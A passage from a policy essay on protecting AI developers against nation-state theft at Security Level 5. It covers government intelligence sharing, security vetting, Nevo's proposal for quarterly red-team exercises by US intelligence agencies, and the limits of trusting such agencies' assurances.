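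Money and training won't solve the whole problem, because governments keep some of the evidence secret. An intelligence agency may know that a rival state can break into a certain network device, or that it has recruited somebody at an AI company. Without that information, a developer could search its own logs and miss the signs. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private background checks are enough at SL5 and think developers may need the government's help with vetting.

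In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that American intelligence agencies regularly share warnings about threats to AI systems and speed up security clearances for key people in the industry. Nevo also wants the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter in realistic exercises. The agencies would use secret software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' logins, including techniques that commercial testers can't reproduce, and developers would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. These exercises would be much closer to a real state attack than any test a private firm could offer.

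The agencies might still hold back their best methods, since a secret flaw becomes useless to them once developers repair it. Giving them a leg-up at the start, as in the bank tests, could partly solve this problem. The agencies would also learn how to break into the country's leading AI developers, which some developers may not want any government to know.

Foreign regulators would have a different problem. An American agency could tell the European Commission that it knew of no successful theft from a developer, but it would probably refuse to explain how thoroughly it had looked or what it could have detected. The Commission would then have to trust the agency on the claim that is hardest to check.
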